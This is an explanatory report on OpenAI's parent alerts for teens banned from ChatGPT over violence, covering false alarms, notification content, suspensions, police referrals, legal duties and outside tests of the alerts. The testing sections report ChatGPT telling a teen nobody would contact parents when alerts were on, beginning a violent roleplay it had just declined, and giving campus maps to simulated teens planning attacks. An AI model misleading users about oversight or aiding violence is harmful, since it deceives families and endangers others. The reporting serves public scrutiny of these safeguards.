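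The error rate for reviewers may be higher than 1 percent, because the harmless chats they see are ones the software has already wrongly flagged. Those chats, which will often include grim stories set in schools, are likely to look much like threats.

Real threats may also be rarer than the example assumes. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If each of them had one chat a week, the example's invented rate of 1 in 100,000 chats would mean 9,000 real threats every week. OpenAI reported over 200 police referrals for the entire third quarter. The comparison is rough, because the company refers only cases it considers imminent and credible, and it must miss some. But the gap is so wide that imminent, credible threats are probably much rarer than the example's rate.

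OpenAI's real error rate for flags is probably below 0.1 percent. Wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of 900 million weekly chats would give reviewers 900,000 harmless conversations to read each week. OpenAI would need either a very large staff or a system that sends reviewers far fewer chats.

OpenAI has not published real figures to replace the invented ones. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, but it does not show how many accounts were banned for violence or how many of those bans were mistaken. According to Bot Mutiny, the October 30 post did not include the number of bans either.

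OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering July to December 2026, the first months of the alert. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to including the number of bans. The share of appeals that succeed would also be useful, but it would be an imperfect measure of mistaken bans, since some teens who did nothing wrong will never appeal and some who did will appeal anyway.

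A ban can also be correct under the rules and still be a false alarm. A teen who uses ChatGPT to write a friend a death threat as a joke has arguably broken the rule on threats, and a reviewer could correctly uphold the flag. The parent then gets the same kind of alert as the parent of a teen who meant it. The table above leaves out such cases, which could easily outnumber the real threats.

A mistaken self-harm alert gives the family a bad fright but leaves the teen's account open, whereas a mistaken violence alert means the teen has also been wrongly banned. If OpenAI lowered its threshold for bans to warn more parents, it would also take ChatGPT away from more teenagers who had done nothing dangerous. It could avoid this by alerting parents before a ban, which its newer notifications about ended chats and suspensions may allow.

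A parent who gets an alert has good reason to find out quickly what happened, but the alert is weak evidence that their child is dangerous. In the invented example, the chance of a real threat is slightly under 50%, which is too high to ignore and about 45,000 times the chance for an ordinary chat. The parent can check things that OpenAI's reviewers can't, such as whether the English assignment exists, whether there has been trouble with the boy named in the chat, and whether there is a gun in the house.

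The lack of an alert doesn't prove much either. In the example, the system misses one of the ten real threats, and reviewers dismiss about one more. The parents of those two teens would get no alert, even if they had linked their accounts.

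## What parents are told, and what OpenAI does besides a ban

When OpenAI bans a teen for violence, it first sends the linked parent a short notice of an "important update" about their child's ChatGPT account. If the parent selects Learn More, OpenAI tells them in a longer message that it has deactivated the account for breaking its usage policies on "Acts of Violence". Engadget described both messages from example screens that OpenAI published in July 2026. The wording may have changed since then, as it has on OpenAI's help pages.

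Judging by the example, the first notice doesn't mention violence, which keeps the news from a sibling or colleague who might see the parent's phone screen. But a busy parent might mistake the notice for a routine account message and leave it until the evening.

OpenAI can send the alert by email, text message or push notification. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that parents automatically received warnings about acute distress through one or all of these. By August, parents could choose the channel. On its late-November help page, OpenAI added that the channel may depend on the parent's settings and the contact details OpenAI has. Parents can check their settings under "Manage notifications" in the parental controls.

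### What the message leaves out

According to the November page, a notification may include a brief description of the type of concern, a statement that OpenAI has closed the account, and, "when available", either support resources or a way to contact OpenAI Support.

It does not include the conversation, a transcript or the chat history. Asking for them won't help, because Support can't give a parent access to the transcript either. A parent who has read the whole message could therefore still not know:

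- whom the teen threatened, or whether they named anyone at all
- whether they mentioned a date, a place or a weapon
- whether the ban followed one message or weeks of them
- whether a person read the chats before OpenAI closed the account
- whether OpenAI has also contacted the police.

The first of these could matter a great deal to the parent's own safety. The person in danger may live in the same house, though many parents would probably think of the school when they read "Acts of Violence". The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. A parent whose child had written about killing them would apparently get the same message as one whose child had threatened a stranger.

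Vidhya Ramalingam, whose firm Moonshot advised OpenAI, praised the alert for giving parents "a route to more context". Learn More adds only the category of rule, and parents mostly have to ask the teen for anything else. They can ask to see the teen's own notice, which, according to OpenAI's November page on account closures, gives the reason for the closure and what to do next. The notice might not be any more specific than the alert.

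There are good reasons not to send parents the chats. A teen may have told ChatGPT about their health, sexuality or complaints about their parents, and very little of that would help prevent an attack. On its August help page, OpenAI said it shared "only the information needed to help support the teen's safety". But OpenAI could add one sentence without exposing much, for example that the teen had named a classmate or talked about getting a gun. A parent would probably struggle to judge the danger without that kind of detail, and OpenAI has not explained why it tells parents only the category.

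The police can obtain more data than a parent can. Under a policy on government requests that took effect on January 1, OpenAI will disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). So if a frightened parent calls the police, officers could ask OpenAI for the chats that the parent isn't allowed to see.

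### How the advice to parents changed

When OpenAI launched the violence-ban alert, it offered parents much less help with it than with a self-harm alert. It has since narrowed the difference by rewriting its help page.

| Help page (2026) | Support resources | When to contact emergency services after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| August | Promised only for self-harm alerts | No specific advice |
| Late October | Possible with any alert, "when available" | If the teen may harm themselves or face an immediate threat |
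| Late November | Same as October | If the teen may harm themselves or someone else, or anyone is in immediate danger |

In August, the parent of a banned teen could expect to learn what OpenAI had detected, what it had done to the account and how to contact Support. OpenAI offered crisis helplines and other support information to parents who received self-harm alerts.

By late October, OpenAI had added a section on how to respond to any safety notification. It advised parents to check in with the teen, ask about their immediate safety and listen without judgment, then help the teen contact someone they trust, a qualified professional or a crisis helpline. OpenAI also linked to Find a Helpline, a directory of crisis services in many countries.

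This was sensible advice, but OpenAI seems to have written it with self-harm in mind. OpenAI told parents in this section to call the emergency services if the teen was in danger, but did not mention a teen who might be a danger to others. Elsewhere on the same page, it did advise calling them if "someone may be in immediate danger". OpenAI added "or someone else" to the section between late October and late November, at least three months after it announced an alert about violence.

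A parent whose teen is banned for violence may need to decide quickly whether to lock up guns or knives, tell the school, or warn the family of a child the teen may have threatened. The November page still has no advice on these decisions. The alert itself may link to more specific help.

### Ended chats and temporary suspensions

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced two responses to violent conversations that are milder than a ban, as part of a wider set of safeguards. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, Constantin (2026) reported that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if someone seemed to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ended several chats for that reason, OpenAI might pause the account, which its help pages call a temporary suspension. Both measures apply to adults as well as teens.

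According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it was working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on these earlier, automated interventions. It gave no start date more specific than "the next few weeks". By November 16, OpenAI was directing users to a help page for people whose chats it had ended or whose accounts it had suspended over violence, so the measures were probably in use by then.

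With these additions, OpenAI has four main responses to violent conversations. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, as OpenAI described them up to late November 2026.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Alert to a linked parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended chat | Signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone | ChatGPT, automatically | Possible, but not yet available for every account |
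| Temporary suspension | Serious concern about violence, for instance after several ended chats | Not clear | Possible, but not yet available for every account |
| Ban | Breaking the Usage Policies on violence | Trained staff, according to the April post; less definite since | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI, after a deeper investigation and with expert help in difficult cases | OpenAI mentions none |

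A teen does not have to go through these steps in order. Someone who asks for help with a planned attack could lose the account even if ChatGPT has never ended one of their chats.

OpenAI warns some users before banning them, but it does not list these warnings among the events that trigger a safety notification, so a parent would probably not hear about one.

OpenAI has published little about how suspensions work. A suspension lasts "for a period of time", and OpenAI hasn't said how many ended chats lead to one. The teen can appeal through a link in the suspension email.

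#### Alerts before a ban

On October 30, OpenAI said it was "working to introduce" alerts for parents when it paused a teen's account for repeatedly discussing violence. In its November help page, OpenAI said it may notify a linked parent of an ended conversation as well as a suspension. It was introducing these notifications gradually and warned that they might not yet be available for every teen's account. A parent who gets no alert therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT has never ended one of their teen's chats or the feature hasn't reached them.

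These alerts could fix an awkward feature of the July system, in which OpenAI told parents about violence only after banning the teen from ChatGPT. A parent might now hear after the first worrying chat, while the teen still has the account and may be easier to talk to. If the chats continue, the parent could get a second alert, about a suspension, before any ban.

The lower threshold will probably also produce more false alarms. Ending a chat is a small penalty, so OpenAI can let ChatGPT do it automatically and accept some mistakes. It does more harm to tell a parent that their child's chat raised a serious concern about violence when the chat was a horror story. OpenAI has not made clear whether a person checks the chat before the company sends such an alert.

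The July 13 note also appears in OpenAI's *Presentem el control parental* (2025), the Catalan edition of the launch announcement. The note describes situations in which a teen "may need urgent adult support". A teen banned for violence may well fit that description, but one ended chat is much weaker evidence of an emergency.

#### Only in Chat mode

Only conversations in Chat mode, ChatGPT's ordinary text chat, can trigger these endings and suspensions. OpenAI excludes voice mode, Work mode (which can run code and visit websites), and Codex (its coding tool).

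Voice mode looks like the most serious gap for families, because this system would not end a spoken conversation in which a teen talked about hurting someone. Parents can switch voice mode off for a linked teen, but they would need to know about the gap. OpenAI does not limit bans to Chat mode, so a spoken threat might still get the teen banned and trigger the July alert.

### Limits on information about weapons and past attacks

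In its October 30 announcement, OpenAI also announced changes to what ChatGPT will tell people. Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) that the announcement came amid growing scrutiny of AI companies over the risks to young users and the companies' role in detecting threats.

ChatGPT will give all users fewer details about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even details available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain which weapons and equipment the attacker used or how the attacker got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. These limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, including historical research. Constantin reported that people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and their community, and how to recognise warning signs.

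ChatGPT is to withhold from teens practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if the teen has shown no sign of violent intent. For adults, OpenAI described similar caution only when their recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence. It did not define those signs and said it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

Teens can still ask ChatGPT for help with preventing or calming violence, finding support, or reaching a trusted adult. But some harmless questions will get worse answers. A 17-year-old who hunts with her family, or a teen who wants to know how a burglar alarm works, may find ChatGPT less useful than an adult would.

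A big advantage of these limits over the parent alerts is that they don't require a linked account. If ChatGPT correctly treats a user as under 18, it can refuse to explain how to make a gun without having to work out what the teen intends. But a refusal doesn't alert any adult to the request, and a teen ChatGPT mistakes for an adult would get the adult limits.

### Police referrals

OpenAI said on October 30 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is a little more than two a day worldwide. Rijo notes that the company did not give figures for earlier quarters or say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, or how many led to arrests.

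Without an earlier figure for comparison, the number can't be used to measure the effect of OpenAI loosening its referral criteria after the June 2025 ban. It also doesn't measure how often OpenAI reports teenagers, since the 200 may include teens with linked parents or only adults.

The count covers only cases that OpenAI chose to report. It excludes governments' emergency requests for user data, which OpenAI counts separately.

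OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Rijo describes the other case, that of a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

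The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

The Brazilian case shows what a referral can involve, including how far a report may travel before it reaches local police. But it's probably not one of the 200. If the authorities held the man for 54 days without a break, they detained him around June 20, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. It's also hard to know whether the referral stopped a killing, since he may never have intended to carry one out.

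The lawyer's complaint would apply to teenagers too, because ChatGPT's replies can change how a user's messages look. If ChatGPT suggested a violent turn in a story and the teen went along with it, investigators who saw only the teen's messages could easily mistake the story for a real plan.

#### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI may publish more in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027, which it plans to update every six months. The company said the report would explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers, and would include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

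OpenAI decides which data are relevant. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, or how often age prediction is wrong. The number of banned teens whom OpenAI also referred to the police would show how often it uses both responses.

### When both a parent and the police might hear

OpenAI alerts parents when it bans a linked teen for violence, even if it doesn't believe an attack is imminent. It refers users to police only when the risk is imminent and credible, regardless of their age or family settings.

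In the earlier invented example, a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that he will hurt a named classmate on Friday, December 18. If OpenAI bans him but doubts that he is about to act, it alerts a linked parent but does not contact the police. If it thinks the danger is imminent and credible, it also refers him to the police. If he has no linked parent, OpenAI might tell only the police, or nobody.

OpenAI's published rules don't prevent it from both alerting a parent and referring the same case to law enforcement. If the events of June 2025 happened today with a 17-year-old whose account was linked to a parent's, both messages should go out, since O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer such a case.

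OpenAI has not explained whether it would alert the parent or the police first. A parent who hears early could lock up a gun or keep the teen at home. They could also start a furious argument with someone who is close to violence, or delete messages that the police need. If the parent is the intended victim, it may be safer for the police to arrive first. The order matters more when a threat includes a date than when it is vague.

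Police and parents also get different information. In the Brazilian case, investigators received at least the user's side of the conversation, while a parent is told only a category. Yet in most cases that fall between the two thresholds, the parent has to decide whether to call the police without having read what worried the company.

### Whether the law requires OpenAI to tell anyone

In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (roughly, "OpenAI suspended an account over gun violence but didn't report it"), the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) argues that even if the Tumbler Ridge chats fell short of the threshold OpenAI chose for police referrals, a court could still find that the company had a legal duty to report them.

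On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the decision not to call the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) describes eight claims under California law and notes that no court has applied the duty to warn, which is central to the case, to an AI company. According to 정, the province wants OpenAI to repay public money spent on recovery after the shooting. It is also asking the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. If the province wins, OpenAI may no longer be free to set its referral threshold alone.

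According to 정, the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases make two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI was negligent because it saw the danger and failed to report it. The second is that ChatGPT was a defective product, designed to accept and reinforce a user's violent thoughts instead of restraining them. The second argument could succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to report the danger.

A platform's legal duty to report may vary from country to country. In South Korea, according to 정, no statute requires private platforms to report people who are planning ordinary violent crimes. Someone suing over a failure to report would have to base the duty on something else, such as general legal principles. South Korea's product liability law covers only movable goods, so it would be difficult to apply to an online chatbot.

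A Korean company could also get into trouble for reporting too much. Korean privacy law allows disclosure when there is an urgent threat to life or physical safety, but people can dispute whether a particular conversation met that test. 정 also points out that a company that actively searches for dangerous chats may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason not to look. He doesn't think they can give up detection in response. He recommends that they decide in advance who may report a threat and on what grounds, and keep records that nobody can alter later.

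In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, does require hosting services to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it presumably accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. It's less clear that Article 18 covers a private conversation with ChatGPT. The Act defines hosting as storing information provided by users, at their request, which could describe a saved chat but more obviously describes a post on a social network.

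Article 18 doesn't mention parents, and the dispute over Tumbler Ridge is also about the police. OpenAI cited no legal requirement when it announced the violence-ban alert on July 16, which suggests the alert is voluntary. Child-safety law in some countries or US states could still require OpenAI to tell parents.

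## Whether the alerts work

A violence-ban alert can help only if it reaches the parent in time and the parent can do something useful with it. Outside tests of whether ChatGPT's alerts about self-harm and eating disorders arrive have had poor results. Nobody appears to have published a test of the violence-ban alert, and the evidence on whether telling a parent prevents violence is mostly indirect.

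### The Common Sense Media test

The most thorough test so far is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on October 7, 2026. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer them a safe version. The institute gets some of its money from the technology industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has complete editorial independence.

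The institute's testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18 and half after. In the first round, from July 13 to August 17, they used paid accounts, some registered as 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others as 17-year-olds without one. In the second round, from August 25 to September 28, they added free accounts, other teen ages and several accounts registered as 19-year-olds. They repeated the prompts to see what the launch had changed, though the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between rounds.

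The testers ran a dedicated experiment to find out how much it took to set off a parent alert. They also recorded any alerts that came in during their ordinary mental-health testing.

For the experiment, they opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before the first conversation. They played four invented teenagers: a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who was cutting herself, and two girls of 16 and 17 with eating disorders. Each conversation had a set length, which ranged from under 5 minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters. The messages were explicit from the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to alert the parent within an hour, but no alert arrived in that time or later.

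The ordinary testing did produce alerts, four in all.

| Test | Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing, before the launch | One paid account, age 13 | 990 prompts on 13 clinical conditions, over several weeks | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| Ordinary testing, after the launch | Another paid account, age 13 | 450 prompts on many conditions | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
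| Dedicated experiment | More than a dozen new free accounts | One explicit conversation each, up to an hour long | None |

News reports such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) focused on the total number of alerts. Many of the prompts were about conditions such as psychosis or ADHD, which OpenAI doesn't list as grounds for an alert, so two in 450 is not a success rate. OpenAI does list self-harm and disordered eating, and each of those topics produced one alert. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for ChatGPT to mention a crisis resource, which is different from alerting a parent.

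By that measure, the alerts for the account used after the launch worked fairly well. OpenAI sent the alert about disordered eating on September 11, one day after it switched on that kind of notification. However, neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not send another when the testers kept discussing the same subjects for the rest of the testing. A parent who had dealt with the first alert might have thought the trouble was over.

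The dedicated experiment is the more worrying result, even though it was small. If each of 13 accounts had a 21 percent chance of producing an alert, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no alerts at all. So if the accounts were a fair test, the true chance of an alert after one explicit conversation was probably below about one in five.

#### Does an account need a history?

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on how much troubling conversation an account has built up than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teen who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then has a first crisis might get no more protection than a new user.

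There is little evidence for this. The accounts that produced alerts also differed in that they were paid, while those that produced none were free, and at least one had probably been linked for much longer. One of the alerts after the launch also dates from August 28, three days into the second round of testing, so unless the testers had already been using that account, it had days of history rather than weeks.

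Outside testers also can't tell whether a missing alert means that detection failed, because they see only whether an alert arrives. OpenAI's software may have missed these conversations, or a reviewer may have read them and decided against an alert. OpenAI would need to fix these two faults in different ways.

#### Teens with adult accounts

The testers also tried to get ChatGPT to recognise a child using an adult's account. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from the accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, both during and outside school hours. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teen version.

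OpenAI's age prediction uses patterns over time, so a week may have been too short. Still, it's hard to think of stronger evidence than a user stating their age. A parent looking over a teen's shoulder could see ChatGPT talking as if to a 13-year-old and assume the protections were on.

#### What ChatGPT itself told the teens

ChatGPT's own replies can urge a teen to talk to someone, which matters for the many families without linked accounts. The institute compared ChatGPT's replies to 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, before and after the launch. The share that encouraged the teen to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. But the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, and urgent language such as "right now" or "call 911" became less common.

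ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked and notifications were on. A teen who believes this may feel tricked after learning that a parent got an alert, and then hide things better or unlink the account.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argued that the testing did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work. In the Reuters story carried by Geo News, a spokesperson pointed to the delay between linking accounts and the alerts becoming active, and suggested that the testers may have finished most of their work before then.

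A company representative told Tech Times UK that the delay happens once, when a parent asks to link the accounts, because OpenAI performs "several checks" to confirm identity. The representative raised the risk of linking a teen to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in under an hour.

OpenAI told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, but the longest conversation in the dedicated experiment lasted one hour. If a tester linked an account and started typing straight away, the whole conversation could have ended before the alerts were active, which is a serious objection to the experiment.

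The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None produced an alert, so the delay can't be the whole explanation. But the institute did not publish how many accounts were in each group, and the strength of the result depends on that. If six accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and each had a 39 percent chance of producing an alert, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none did. Six missed alerts would be a bad result for a safety feature, but a much less certain one than "more than a dozen" suggests.

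The objection is weaker against the first round of ordinary testing. A delay in linking might explain an alert that came three hours after the first crisis-level message, if the tester began at once, but not one that came three days after.

OpenAI's explanation also raises a problem of its own. The testers believed that they had successfully linked each account before they began, so the product evidently gave them no clear sign that the alerts weren't ready. OpenAI added a warning to its help page only afterwards. And the identity checks, whatever they are, did not stop the testers from linking accounts for children who didn't exist. (The adults may have been easy to verify, and OpenAI has not described what it checks.)

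The institute's comparison with other products is less fair to OpenAI. When it tested mental-health apps made for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes of the first message of this kind. Calling quickly is more practical for an app whose users are expected to be in distress. OpenAI has over a billion users a week, and most of them are asking about something else. The institute accepts that some difference is reasonable, but argues that parents should not hear nothing after 15 minutes of explicit conversation.

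### Why these results don't measure the violence-ban alert

None of the four invented teenagers threatened anyone else, and the ordinary testing that produced the four alerts was about mental health. The Youth AI Safety Institute also holds products to a stricter standard for certain severe harms, which includes detecting at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists those harms as suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, delusional beliefs and disordered eating. The list doesn't include violence against other people, though the institute says it is developing tests for more categories.

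The assessment does include some violent roleplay. ChatGPT told one tester that it would not act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, but began the scene in the next sentence. In another test it narrated a father and daughter escaping a shooting at a carnival. These tests show what ChatGPT will write for a teen. The institute does not report that OpenAI banned any of its accounts, and a parent could get a violence-ban alert only after a ban.

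The four alerts and the dozen cases without one don't directly measure how often parents are told of a ban for violence. Some of the findings probably apply to ban alerts too, because the delay after linking affects safety notifications in general and none of them cover a 13-year-old with an adult account.

The rest may not apply to violence alerts, because the two kinds of alert can fail at different points. For self-harm, OpenAI has to decide that a conversation is serious enough to tell a parent, whereas for violence it has already decided to close the account and only has to tell the parent. If OpenAI fails to notice a threat, the teen keeps the account and the parent hears nothing, as in the experiment's missed cases. But once there is a ban, messaging the linked parent should be simple, so delivery may well be more reliable than it was for self-harm.

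It's also unclear how quickly the violence-ban alert should arrive. When OpenAI's representative described the one-hour commitment, they gave suicide and eating disorders as examples, followed by "etc."

A proper test of the violence-ban alert would require a tester to make convincing threats until OpenAI closed the account. The tester might also lose their other accounts or get a visit from the police. OpenAI could solve this by giving outside testers marked accounts, which its reviewers would treat normally but not refer to the police. The institute has asked OpenAI for more access of this general kind, both before and after product releases.

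### Other tests of the parent alerts

In December 2025, *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* (Nelson, 2025) described a test in which Nelson posed as a 13-year-old and repeatedly told ChatGPT that she had a gun and planned to hurt herself and others. More than 48 hours later, she had received no alert.

Nelson wrote the article for BrightCanary, which sells software that monitors what children type, and ends it by recommending that software. The company gains if parents think OpenAI's free alerts are useless. The result may still be true, but outsiders can't check it because Nelson did not publish the full conversation or say how long the accounts had been linked.

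The test also came seven months before the violence-ban alert. In December 2025 OpenAI promised to warn parents only about self-harm, so her threats to herself should have triggered a warning, but her threats to others would not have. Nelson doesn't mention losing the account, although repeated threats with a gun look like a clear breach of the rules on violence. Perhaps OpenAI's reviewers never saw the threats, or perhaps they recognised that it was a test.

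She tried again over several weeks, this time writing about self-harm. Posing as a 13-year-old, she wrote that she wanted to end her life, had a gun and had taken an overdose. According to *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* (Nelson, 2026), no alert arrived. If so, weeks of alarming messages were not enough to trigger one that winter, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's theory unless OpenAI changed the system before the summer.

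Nelson had also asked ChatGPT what parents would hear about. Its long list included threats to seriously harm others and questions about how to use weapons, though OpenAI's published material mentioned only self-harm. When she asked as the teenager, ChatGPT told her that nobody would contact her parents. Parents and teens would do better to read the help page than to ask ChatGPT about the alerts.

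The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the parental controls with a simulated teen account when the controls were new. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* (Zhu) reports "delayed enforcement" among other gaps. This agrees with the later results on timing, but the test was too early to cover the July 2026 alert.

According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, researchers posed as vulnerable teens and moved step by step from a grievance towards planning an attack, and ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus. They weren't testing the violence-ban alert, and the failures eWeek lists are all in the chatbots' answers. The same conversations on linked accounts could have shown whether OpenAI bans such a user and how soon a parent finds out.

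### What people knew before school attacks

Even if alerts always reached parents, they would prevent violence only if parents learned something new and acted on it. The best evidence on this comes from the US Secret Service, which has studied school attacks since the late 1990s to find out what people knew beforehand, though none of its studies is about chatbots.

| Study | Cases | Finding most relevant to an alert |
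|---|---|---|
| *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002) | 37 attacks by 41 attackers, 1974–2000 | In 30 of the attacks, someone else knew of the idea or plan |
| *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) | 41 attacks, 2008–2017 | About three-quarters of those who used guns got them from the home of a parent or close relative |
| *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) | 67 foiled plots by 100 plotters, 2006–2018 | Friends, classmates and other peers most often noticed the plotters' communications |

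The 2002 study by Vossekuil, Fein, Reddy and colleagues, for the Secret Service and the Department of Education, found that someone knew about 30 of the attacks in advance. In 28 of those, that person was a peer (a friend, schoolmate or sibling). The behaviour of 36 of the 41 attackers had worried at least one adult, but worried adults did not usually know there was a plan.

The best argument for telling parents is probably that a teen may treat ChatGPT more like a friend than a teacher, and write things there that no adult would otherwise hear. An alert could give a parent who has been uneasy for months a specific reason to search the teen's bedroom. The finding about guns also supports telling parents, because in many of these cases a parent or relative controlled the place where the weapon was.

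The plots in the 2021 study failed because someone reported what they had seen, most often another young person and sometimes a relative. The Secret Service also warned that removing a student from school does not end the danger, since some of the plotters had recently left the schools they meant to attack. Banning a teen from ChatGPT does not end the danger either, but a parent who knows about the ban can at least watch what the teen does next.

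#### When a parent did know

In February 2018, a grandmother in Everett, Washington, found plans for a school shooting in her 18-year-old grandson's journal and called the police, the city's *Daily Herald* reported. Police arrested him before he could attack anyone. She had read the plans, whereas a parent who gets a violence-ban alert learns only that there was a violation.

A case in Georgia is closer to OpenAI's alert. The FBI's Atlanta office said in September 2024 that the bureau had received tips in May 2023 about online threats to shoot up a school. Local officers interviewed a 13-year-old boy and his father. The boy denied making the threats. The father said there were hunting guns in the house but his son could not use them unsupervised. Sixteen months later, the authorities charged the boy with killing two pupils and two teachers at Apalachee High School, and prosecutors said his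 father had given him the rifle.

In November 2021, staff at Oxford High School in Michigan called in a 15-year-old's parents to warn them about his drawing of a gun and a bleeding figure. They did not take him home, and nobody searched his backpack, which had a pistol in it. He killed four students a few hours later. Juries convicted both parents of involuntary manslaughter in 2024.

The parents in Georgia and Michigan got more information than OpenAI provides, and from people they could question face to face. An alert can't do much if the parent doesn't believe it or won't lock up the gun. Cases in which a parent prevented violence rarely make the news, so these examples can't show how often a warning works.

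#### Why the studies can't show the effect of an alert

Someone knew beforehand in 30 of 37 attacks, but the Secret Service studies can't show that telling a parent would have stopped most of them. The studies have no comparison group of similar teenagers whose parents did not hear.

Another limitation is that the figure measures how often attackers had told someone, while a parent who receives an alert wants to know how often teenagers who say such things become attackers. The two rates can be very different because very many teenagers say something violent and very few attack a school. The same rarity makes false alarms so likely when OpenAI scans chats.

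The study of foiled plots is also hard to interpret because it includes only plots that someone discovered, so every case in it is a success for reporting. Nobody knows how many of the 100 plotters would have gone through with an attack. Most of these young people had been talking to other people, and someone who tells only a chatbot may be lonelier, more secretive or less serious.

### What schools have learned from monitoring software

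School monitoring software is a more practical comparison. Many American school districts pay companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The software alerts school staff to signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other trouble.

The false-alarm rate can be very high. Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press examined records from Lawrence, Kansas, for *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (2025). The surveillance tool Gaggle had flagged nearly 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds were not a problem, including more than 200 that came from homework.

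That leaves about 400 incidents, or roughly 40 a month, that staff thought worth some attention. These could include anything from a suicide plan to a pupil having a miserable week, so they may not all have been dangers. Still, the figures suggest that a scanner can find real problems even when most of its alerts are wrong.

Lurye also reported on Polk County, Florida, where nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Being taken away for a psychiatric examination may have saved some of those children's lives and traumatised others, but we can't tell from the count how many were in each group.

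The clearest example of harm is the arrest of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. She made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with friends who had been teasing her. The school's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same day. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in jail. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest and a psychological evaluation. The chief executive of Gaggle, which makes the software, told the Associated Press that the school had not used it as intended, and that he wished the school had treated the case as a teachable moment.

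Police involvement does not seem unusual. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, found that 44 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring software knew of a pupil whom the police had contacted because of it. The share of flagged pupils whom the police contact could be far smaller, because the survey counted teachers who had heard of such a case.

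Hardly anyone has measured the benefits that might offset these harms. Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed school monitoring software in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023). School staff told them the software had identified pupils nobody else had noticed. But they found almost no research on whether it reduces suicide, and the evidence on violence is no better.

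#### How far the comparison goes

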